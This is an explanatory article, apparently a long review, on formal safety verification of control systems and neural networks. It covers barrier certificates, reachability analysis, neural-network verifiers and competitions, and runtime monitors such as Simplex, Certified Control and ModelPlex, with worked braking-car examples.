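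A solver can produce an invalid certificate, so its result needs an exact check. Panja and Platzer (2025) give an example in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, and warn that exact procedures for real arithmetic can run out of time on such checks. They search for the certificate and an algebraic witness of its validity in a single optimisation, then convert the numbers to fractions and test the resulting matrix again. The older *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* refines the numerical solution until it can recover fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

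The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a tool that learns polynomial Lyapunov functions and accepts them after a floating-point sum-of-squares check. The tool accepted seven functions, but only three of them passed a check of the exact conditions.

For a fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, so Prajna and Jadbabaie expected the method to scale well. But the growth is still steep. A template of degree four has 15 coefficients for two variables, 1,001 for ten and 316,251 for fifty, and the matrices the solver has to handle grow too.

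### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis needs no template. It starts with the whole set of possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in a moment later, then repeats this for the next moment. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered. (The sets also have to cover the times between the steps.)

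Suppose the car's speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, its distance from the obstacle is between 50 and 52 metres, and it brakes at 5 m/s². After one second the speed is between 14 and 16 m/s, and the car has travelled between 16.5 and 18.5 metres, so the distance is between 31.5 and 35.5 metres. Repeating this calculation until the car stops gives a smallest possible distance of 5.9 metres. Each pair of speed and distance ranges forms a box, and the list of boxes can serve as a certificate because a checker can confirm separately that each box contains every state the car can reach from the previous one in the next step.

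Boxes work well here because the fastest car that starts closest to the obstacle stays the worst case throughout. In other systems, they quickly become much larger than the true set of states. For example, if the states of a weight on a frictionless spring are plotted with position on one axis and suitably scaled speed on the other, they rotate around a centre. After an eighth of a turn, a square set of states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square that contains it has sides about 1.4 times as long. If each step starts from the previous step's enlarged square, the calculated square is 16 times as wide as the original after eight steps, although the true set is back where it began. Engineers reduce this error by using other shapes, such as ellipsoids or polygons, or by taking different steps.

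More exact methods divide the state space into a grid, which limits how many variables they can handle. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Methods that use simple shapes can handle more variables, but they produce sets that are larger than necessary and may touch the unsafe region even when the system is safe. Unless the sets stop growing and settle inside a region already covered, the proof applies only up to the time the calculation reached.

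### Proofs for hybrid systems

The 42.8 metres apply to one speed and one set of brakes, but the derivation worked for any v, b, A and e. A theorem prover can preserve this generality. KeYmaera X, which Fulton, Platzer and others introduced in 2015, is a proof assistant for hybrid systems. Panja and Platzer write the kind of claim it proves as

Init → [(Ctrl; ODEs)*] Safe.

Ctrl is the controller's decision, and ODEs are the differential equations that describe the car's motion until the next decision. The star means that this cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the car starts in a state that satisfies Init, it is safe after any number of cycles.

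The invariant for the car is v² ≤ 2bd, and the user has to prove the same three facts about it as for the summing program's invariant. The proof that a cycle preserves it has two cases. If the controller brakes, v² − 2bd stays constant, so the invariant stays true. If the controller lets the car accelerate, it has already checked the distance, so the invariant is true at the end of the cycle. It is also true throughout the cycle, because v² − 2bd only increases while the car accelerates. A manufacturer could then insert the numbers for each model of car without a new proof.

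These proofs often need a person to invent the invariant. *Sound Invariant Generation for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* describes a toolbox for KeYmaera X that combines several automatic search methods, including vector barrier certificates, which use several functions at once. One system in Sogokon and colleagues' paper shows why this helps. It has two variables that start at or below zero, and each changes at a rate equal to the other's value. Neither variable can rise while the other is at or below zero, so the two conditions together keep both variables there, though neither condition is enough by itself.

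When polynomial equations describe a system's motion, an algorithm can decide whether the system can ever leave a region defined by polynomial inequalities. But Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to use exact real arithmetic to search for regions the system cannot leave, because the known algorithms are too slow. Their worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Users of a theorem prover can often get further by splitting a large claim into smaller ones with fewer variables each, but this takes more human work.

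### Control barrier functions

In the braking example, the certificate also defined which actions the controller was allowed to take. Control barrier functions turn this into a general design method. The engineer finds a function B and permits only control inputs that keep B at or below zero, instead of proving that one controller is safe.

The usual rule lets B increase while it is negative, but no faster than −αB, where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may rise, so it never becomes positive. Sogokon and colleagues discuss the same inequality, for systems without a free control input, as the "exponential-type" barrier certificate.

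For the car, let u be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. Then v² − 2bd changes at the rate 2v(u + b), and the rule becomes

u ≤ −b + α(2bd − v²)/(2v).

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the rule limits the car's acceleration to 5 m/s² at a distance of 80 metres, which is more than its engine can deliver. At 60 metres the car may keep its speed but not increase it. At 50 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres at the full 5 m/s². With a larger α, the car may brake later and harder.

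Any controller can propose an acceleration, and a small program then replaces a forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. The replacement can be computed quickly even for a machine with many motors, because in most mechanical systems the rule is a linear inequality in the control inputs. This method assumes that the program responds without delay, so if it runs only every tenth of a second, the engineer needs an additional margin of the kind calculated earlier.

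The hard part is finding B, because in every state where B ≤ 0, some input within the machine's limits has to satisfy the rule. For the car, full braking always does. A drone with weak motors or a robot arm near the end of its range may have states where no available input satisfies the rule, and the engineer then has to choose a different B that excludes them. Proving that a suitable input exists in every state where B ≤ 0 is usually harder than verifying one fixed controller, and like the search for a barrier certificate, it gets harder with each added variable. A neural network can also represent B, but then the verifier has to analyze the network as well.

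### Certificates proposed by a language model

In LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues' system, the untrusted producer is OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model receives the equations, the starting and unsafe regions and any limits on the controls, and returns a formula for the certificate and, if necessary, one for the controller. LLM2Cert tests the certificate's conditions on a few thousand sample states, which exposes many bad guesses quickly, and then passes the conditions to SMT solvers or to Lean. In Lean, the same model writes the proofs and revises them in response to error messages, but it can't change the statements it has to prove. When a candidate fails, the model can use the counterexample or the failed proof to propose another, up to five times in 40 minutes.

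In one case, two variables x₁ and x₂ start within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, together with a controller that pulls both variables inwards. SMT solvers confirmed that the starting region lies inside the circle, that the unsafe disc lies outside it and that the controller stays within its limits. The last condition is that the function decreases everywhere on the circle. This condition contains a cosine, and the solver timed out on it after 30 seconds. The model's first Lean proof used a name Lean couldn't find, and its second misapplied a theorem. Lean accepted the third, which shows that the function falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

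Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 systems. They selected 80 from 233 entries in earlier papers and a textbook, made 11 by extending some of these, and constructed 14 new ones with five to ten variables.

| Version | From the literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Feedback, SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
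| Feedback, Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Complete system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row covers the complete system's successes that needed no feedback. Those runs could use both kinds of checker, which explains why the row is ahead of the next two. The solvers and Lean are suited to different certificates. When Cao and colleagues gave each of them the same 81 successful certificates, the solvers verified all 41 that involved only polynomials, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean verified 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes for each.

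Five older tools could handle 51 of the 105 systems between them. They verified 19 by their own standards, and 11 of those certificates also met the exact conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51. Much of the difference in standards concerns tolerances. Several older tools leave out a small ball around the resting point when they prove that a system settles down, because the quantities inside it are too small for their numerical methods. Some also accept a solver's answer to a slightly loosened version of the problem. LLM2Cert failed on two of the 19 systems that the older tools verified, so it doesn't fully replace them.

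LLM2Cert failed on 24 systems, with little sign in the records of mathematical obstacles. In ten cases the model ran out of time during a Lean proof, and in six it produced no usable formula before the deadline. Three runs ended with invalid Lean output, three with other Lean timeouts, and one because the model's provider limited requests. In the remaining case, the model gave up. A longer deadline would probably solve some of these cases, but the results don't show how many, or whether all 24 systems have a certificate.

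The success rate is 83% on systems from the literature and 60% on the 25 added systems. The added systems are mostly harder, which may account for the whole difference. But the model may also have been trained on some of the published systems and their certificates, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. None of the added systems has more than ten variables, so the benchmark provides no evidence about machines with fifty. It also leaves out systems with random disturbances.

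When the task is to find a region that the system never leaves, any non-empty region counts as a success, however small. LLM2Cert solved 7 of 13 such tasks, its lowest success rate, and an engineer would still have to check whether the regions it found are large enough to be useful.

Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety or stability, which protects against an error like the one in the 2004 theorem. To check that a given candidate meets the conditions, LLM2Cert relies on an SMT solver for 253 of the 296 conditions in the 81 successful certificates. It has no proof logs for these that a smaller program could check, so the solvers are part of the trusted base. In a separate run that used only Lean, the model proved every condition for 64 of the 81 certificates, and those proofs don't require trusting a solver.

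## What can be certified when the system contains a neural network?

A neural network is a long formula made of simple arithmetic, so in principle a verifier can prove things about it as it would about any other formula. But the formula may contain millions of numbers, and because they come from training, no designer can explain why the network works. Engineers therefore look for fairly narrow guarantees. They try to prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for a given set of inputs, that a network is a valid barrier certificate, or that a vehicle stays safe as long as the network that interprets its camera images makes only small errors.

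### Proving a limit on a network's outputs

Most networks in verification research use a unit called a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is linear in each of these two cases. Once the case is fixed for every unit, the whole network is linear, and standard methods quickly find its largest output. But 300 units have about 10^90 combinations of cases, far too many to check one by one.

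Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The specification is y ≤ 0.6. It is true, since the largest output is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier still has to prove it. Bound propagation computes limits for each unit from the limits on its inputs. The crudest version keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each unit. The first unit is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1, which is too weak to prove the specification. The bound is loose because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second unit is also 1.

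Bounding each unit with a straight line preserves some of this connection. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. ReLU(z) is at least cz for any c between 0 and 1, so with c = 1/4 the second unit is at least (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75. This bound is better but still not enough, and every other c gives a worse one.

The verifier now splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second is never negative, so y ≤ 0. Otherwise the first unit outputs x, and with c = 1/2 the second is at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. Both cases meet the specification without splitting the second unit. On a large network, the verifier keeps splitting wherever the bound is too weak, and it finishes in reasonable time only if it can leave most units unsplit. *The 6th International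 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on combining branch and bound with the line calculations, which they run on graphics processors.

A network of this kind performs a fixed number of operations, so Turing's undecidability argument doesn't apply. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the problem is still NP-complete, even for simple networks. The two-unit network helps explain why. For x between 0 and 1, its output is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring a zero output forces the input to act as a truth value. A condition such as "a or b" needs one more unit, ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both are false and 0 otherwise. Enough such units can turn any SAT problem into the question of whether a network can output all zeros. A verifier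 that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

### From ACAS Xu to the verification competitions

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to replace a large table of advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

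In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear inequalities to ReLUs. It allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function temporarily, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Kaulen and colleagues write that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools resolved all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

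The competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it answered 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, but 1,080 of those questions concern small sentence classifiers. The results for individual benchmarks, some outside the main track, are more informative.

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
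|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 175 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. All 18 questions about the largest network were solved, but some of them allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations other than ReLUs and partly because the benchmark's designers removed the easy questions.

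Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers that Kaulen trained this way. One of them classifies 57.7% of ordinary test images correctly. For 34.6% of the images, α,β-CROWN can prove that the network's answer is correct and stays the same when every colour value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 2 steps, a network of the same design reaches 85.4% and 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images even with 1,000 seconds for each.

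The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Tools don't have to prove that a property holds. Their answer counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers, NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2. SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs from samples and doesn't claim to be sound, had 55. (These totals include counterexamples that were missing or invalid.)

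When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the number of wrong answers rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, to 20 for CORA, and from none to 19 for another tool, NNV. The increases for NeuralSAT and CORA match the 12 and 18 properties they had reported as proved in SoundnessBench, a test set in which every property has a hidden counterexample. All of NNV's errors were on the CIFAR-100 networks, which may be because NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees for large networks.

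### Rounding errors

The tolerance matters because the organisers found counterexamples that violate the specification on one machine but not on another. Computers round the result of almost every operation, and different hardware may round differently or add numbers in a different order. Under a stricter rule that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of such borderline counterexamples depends on the implementation.

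Rounding can also make a proved property completely false. Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.6 and 0.9, with the specification y ≥ 0.5. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so the property is true and easy to prove. But in the 32-bit format that many networks use, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum is rounded down to 16,777,216, and the network outputs 0 for every permitted input.

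In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to exploit floating-point rounding errors systematically. For ordinarily trained image classifiers, they adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter the answer. They then searched among the permitted changes for one that did alter it when the network ran in floating-point arithmetic. They also constructed networks whose weights cause a verifier to reach wrong conclusions, so a certificate about the network's exact formula gives no protection against an untrusted supplier who has designed the weights to exploit rounding.

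One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the result also covers rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another is to prove the property with a margin and show separately that rounding errors can't exceed it. Most trained networks would need only a small margin, but the example above would need one greater than 0.5.

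### Verifiers that supply proofs

The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Wrong answers are penalized, so a tool that gave many of them is unlikely to have come second. However, a false claim of safety goes unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample, whoever wrote the code. If the verifier supplied a proof with each answer, as SAT solvers can, users could check the proof instead of trusting the verifier.

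For the two-unit network, a proof can be very short. It splits the inputs at x = 0 and states that c is 0 for negative x and 1/2 otherwise. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, then repeats two subtractions.

For larger networks, the list of cases can become enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that verifiers have to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support when they produce proofs. This work-in-progress paper proposes proving the property for a smaller, approximate network and separately proving that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes unnecessary parts of a proof. Its best algorithm makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's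 running time.

The checkers are also at an early stage. *PICID* (2025), which presents a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format, identifies only one formally verified checker for neural-network proofs. That checker doesn't support some basic optimisations, so it works only for small networks. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. If a proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, users would still need separate evidence about rounding.

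### Training a network to be the certificate

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move afterwards and on later advice. To prove claims about motion over time, engineers need something like a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most zero at the start, is positive in unsafe states and never increases as the system moves. When they can't find a suitable polynomial, they can train a network to serve as B.

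Training alone doesn't produce a proof, since it uses only a sample of states. Engineers therefore run a learner and a verifier in a loop:

1. The learner trains B on sample states and penalises it wherever it violates a condition.
2. The verifier searches the whole permitted range of states for a violation.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, B is a certificate.

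Suppose the car from the previous section brakes at 5 m/s² from a speed v of at most 20 m/s, at distance d from the obstacle. It needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. A learner with a single ReLU might fit these distances exactly and propose

B = v + 2·ReLU(v − 10) − d.

At 18 m/s, the speed terms fall by 15 per second while −d rises by 18 per second, so B increases and the verifier returns this state as a counterexample. The candidate always requires enough distance to stop. But a car that starts braking at 20 m/s with 40 metres left has B = 0, and by the time it has slowed to 18 m/s, B is 1.6. Like the formula 0 ≤ i ≤ 300 for the summing program, the candidate describes something true but can't serve as its own proof.

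After more training, the learner might propose

B = 2v + 2·ReLU(v − 10) − d.

The speed terms now fall at 10 per second up to 10 m/s and at 20 per second above that, always at least as fast as −d rises. The verifier accepts this function, but it requires 60 metres instead of 40 at 20 m/s. A network with twenty straight pieces instead of two could reduce this to 42 metres, but the verifier would have more cases to check.

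Verification is harder here than for an image classifier of similar size. The conditions have to hold throughout the state space instead of in a small region around one image, and the verifier has to analyse the certificate together with the controller and the equations of motion. The loop may also run forever, and engineers then don't know whether the network is too small, the training is poor or no certificate exists.

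The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks use small systems. One set, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. It includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 6 of the 12 networks correct and found counterexamples for the other 6. NeuralSAT proved 4 correct and PyRAT proved 2. CORA gave one wrong answer.

Another set concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and a network of only 275 parameters. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, and each question covers a ring-shaped region around the resting point. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any of the 80 questions, proving 68 and refuting 12. The benchmark replaces the sines and cosines in the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply only to the approximation.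 Extending them to the original equations, let alone to a real drone, would require bounding the approximation error and showing that the certificate still holds with an error of that size.

### Perception

A specification for a car's camera system ought to require that it recognise every pedestrian, but nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show one. The image benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from a labelled photograph and checking whether small changes to it can alter the network's classification. This check is precise, but it covers only images very similar to that photograph. For example, in MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

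Another approach uses a second network that generates images. One of the competition's benchmarks, cGAN, joins a generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. The verifier therefore has to consider five input numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and three tools answered all 21 questions in 2025. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce and provides no evidence that real roads look like them.

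A perception contract specifies which estimates a neural network may give for each true state. The engineer derives these from the controller by working out how wrong its information can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, so nobody has to define a pedestrian or a runway in pixels. If the network's estimates always stay within the permitted set, an ordinary proof about the vehicle's motion can show that the vehicle stays safe. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit.

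In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate for another tenth of a second only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. If the contract allows the camera system to overstate distances by up to 2%, the controller must require a reading of at least 43.7 metres before accelerating for the old proof to apply. If glare makes the system overstate distances by 10%, violating the contract, a reading of 43.7 metres can mean a true distance of 39.7 metres, which is too short for the car to stop.

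*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts in the controller. While the vehicle is running, the method computes which true states are compatible with the current observation and chooses an action for the riskiest one.

The first case study was a car keeping to a straight lane, a system with three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft that lands by camera (6 variables) and a drone that flies through a series of gates (12 variables). The drone has twice as many variables as any system in the neural-certificate benchmarks. The method can handle it because the proof uses the contract in place of the perception network. An algorithm refines the contract using test data and the safety requirement. The analysis gives the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely, and can also reveal conditions that may be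 unsafe, such as a low sun.

The evidence that a network satisfies its contract is empirical. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* explains that the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof, so engineers compare the system's estimates with the true values in collected data. Sayan Mitra, who helped develop the method, told Quanta Magazine that his team can give a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network meets the bounds. The safety of the whole vehicle still depends on tests of the perception system, so the Quanta article overstates the difference when it contrasts the method with testing, which it says can't provide guarantees.

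The contract does make those tests more useful. Engineers can measure an error in metres or degrees on every image, whereas crashes are rare and hard to learn from. They also know in advance how large an error is acceptable. But they have to collect images in all the weather and light in which the vehicle will operate, because data from clear days can't support an error bound for fog.

In January 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu said that simulations had shown better alignment with the runway. He said one of the biggest challenges was determining the uncertainty in the company's own estimates, which the proof takes as given. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies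 published between 2020 and mid-2025, found that limited real-world validation was a persistent gap in the field.

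## Can safety be checked while the system runs?

A proof completed before a machine starts work has to cover every state the machine might reach and everything its controller might do there. If the controller is a large neural network, such a proof may be impossible to finish. A check during operation only has to cover the current state and the next few moments. But if the check fails, the machine needs a safe fallback action, which engineers have to prepare in advance.

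### The Simplex design

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. The fast program works on the list through a small verified component that lets it reorder entries but not add, delete or change them. This component then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes longer than promised, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

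Sha's Simplex architecture checks the state that each command would lead to before the machine carries out the command, because the machine can't undo a movement and often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. An unverified controller runs the machine as long as each command leaves it in a state from which a verified fallback controller can keep it safe. A verified monitor rejects any other command and hands control to the fallback. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

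*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) calls the states from which the fallback can succeed the recovery region. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². At 30 metres from the obstacle, it hasn't hit anything, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. The fallback needs at least 40 metres, and the monitor has to add a margin for what the car does before the next decision, which is why the earlier threshold for accelerating was 42.8 metres.

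The proof covers the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them. It assumes the unverified controller may issue any command, so a manufacturer can retrain or replace that controller without a new proof. This avoids a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Engineers using Simplex still have to show that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault they have agreed to consider.

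ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance, describes such designs, and the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits in which the second can fly it stably. Sha counts the older laws as simple because engineers had used them for over 25 years and understood them well, which is good evidence from experience but not a proof.

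### Certified Control

Simplex protects against a faulty controller but not against faulty perception. The monitor and the fallback act on positions that other software computes from sensor readings, so if that software fails to detect a pedestrian, neither will react to that pedestrian. Engineers could give the monitor its own, simpler perception, but Jackson and colleagues argue that such a monitor can't meet three demands at once: engineers must be able to verify it, it must prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and it must intervene only when there is real danger.

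One example is a car driving in snow with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Snowflakes reflect the beams too. A monitor that brakes whenever 10% of the readings are close fails to detect a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that, and heavy snow can make it brake on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would help, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

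Certified Control leaves this filtering to the main controller, which has to submit evidence with every action it proposes. The evidence consists of selected sensor readings, each signed by the sensor so that the controller can't invent any. As in proof-carrying code, the controller can be complicated and untrusted because the monitor only checks what it receives.

A LiDAR reading shows that the straight line from the sensor to the reflecting point was clear. To justify driving on, the controller discards the readings it attributes to snow and arranges the others in horizontal rows. The monitor then checks three conditions:

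- **Distance:** every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points and between neighbouring rows stay below set limits.

An obstacle larger than the gaps between beams would block at least one beam, and that beam's reading would be too close. If the controller misclassifies a branch as snow and discards the readings from it, the rows will have a gap and the monitor will reject the certificate.

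Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the path was clear. When they altered the controller to discard readings from the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no error rates.

The monitor has 32 lines of Python, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. However, all but 98 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much verification work the design saves. The saving would be clearer if the controller contained a neural network, because nobody would have to verify the network.

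### What the LiDAR proof covers

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand, in Hoare's style, that the 32 lines carry out the checks in the specification. They also had to show that the specification implies the lane is clear. For this they used a lemma about points on a line: if neighbouring points are at most δ apart and the outermost points are close enough to the ends, every segment longer than δ contains a point. They used the SMT solver Z3 to verify the lemma for 3 to 99 points. They argued the rest of this step informally, and the argument has gaps.

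The most serious gap is that the monitor in the paper accepts a certificate with no LiDAR readings. The certificate lists the heights of the rows separately from the rows, and the specification doesn't require the two lists to have the same length. A controller can therefore submit two heights, for the top and bottom of the lane, and no rows. Every condition on the points is then true because there are no points to violate it. Signatures don't help because there are no readings to sign. The version on the model car calculated the heights from the points, so the gap probably arose when Jackson and colleagues simplified the monitor for the proof. Checking that the two lists have the same length would close the gap.

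The certificate can also miss nearby obstacles. The points have to span the lane only at the stopping distance, and the beams fan out from a single sensor. If the stopping distance is 40 metres, the beams need to cover only a quarter of the lane's width 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who steps into the edge of the lane there could be outside every beam in the certificate.

The stated size limit is also slightly too small. Points may deviate from the height of their row, and the limit counts this deviation once, although points both above and below an obstacle can deviate. With rows 20 centimetres apart and deviations of up to 5 centimetres, the limit is 25 centimetres, but an obstacle 28 centimetres tall can fit between the beams.

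All three errors can be corrected, and none of them is in the code that Jackson and colleagues proved correct. Even with a correct specification, the monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same shape, and it can miss a tall object thin enough to stand between the beams.

They also designed a certificate for lane markings but didn't formally verify its monitor. The controller submits the camera image and the lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart and match visible edges in the image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several wrong lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings.

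### ModelPlex

A proved fallback is safe only if the machine behaves like the model in the proof. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use the model to derive a monitor that tests this during operation. The monitor checks whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next. If so, the new state "inherits the safety proof" (*Slow Down, Move Over*, 2023).

Mitsch and Platzer's example is a tank that must never hold more than m litres of water. The controller measures the contents x at least every ε seconds and sets the net inflow f to at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. To derive the monitor, the theorem prover KeYmaera X takes the statement "some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones" and turns it into ordinary arithmetic. For the tank, the result amounts to

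−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and x⁺ = x + ft ≥ 0,

where t is the time since the last measurement and x⁺ is the new one. The limits on f check the controller, and the equation for x⁺ checks the physics. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls monitors for these two purposes controller monitors and model monitors.

Suppose the limit is 100 litres, the tank holds 99, and the controller sets an inflow of 0.2 litres per second. A second later the tank should hold 99.2 litres. If the sensor shows 99.6, the tank is still below its limit, but water is entering that the model doesn't include. The proof no longer applies, so the monitor triggers the fallback.

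*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex's monitors with those in Simplex. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model and proves them correct. The monitors test the whole model as well as the control decisions. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues ran monitors of this kind on commodity robot hardware.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the monitor can detect a deviation only through its physical effects, so the deviation has already begun when the alarm comes. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only if there is a known limit on how far the machine can depart from its model. Without such a limit, the fallback can only try to reduce the harm.

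Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The monitor can detect the weak braking within a tenth of a second, but its fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. To make the car safe on this road, the designers would have had to assume the weaker braking from the start and keep 50 metres free.

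### Verifying a neural certificate a few seconds ahead

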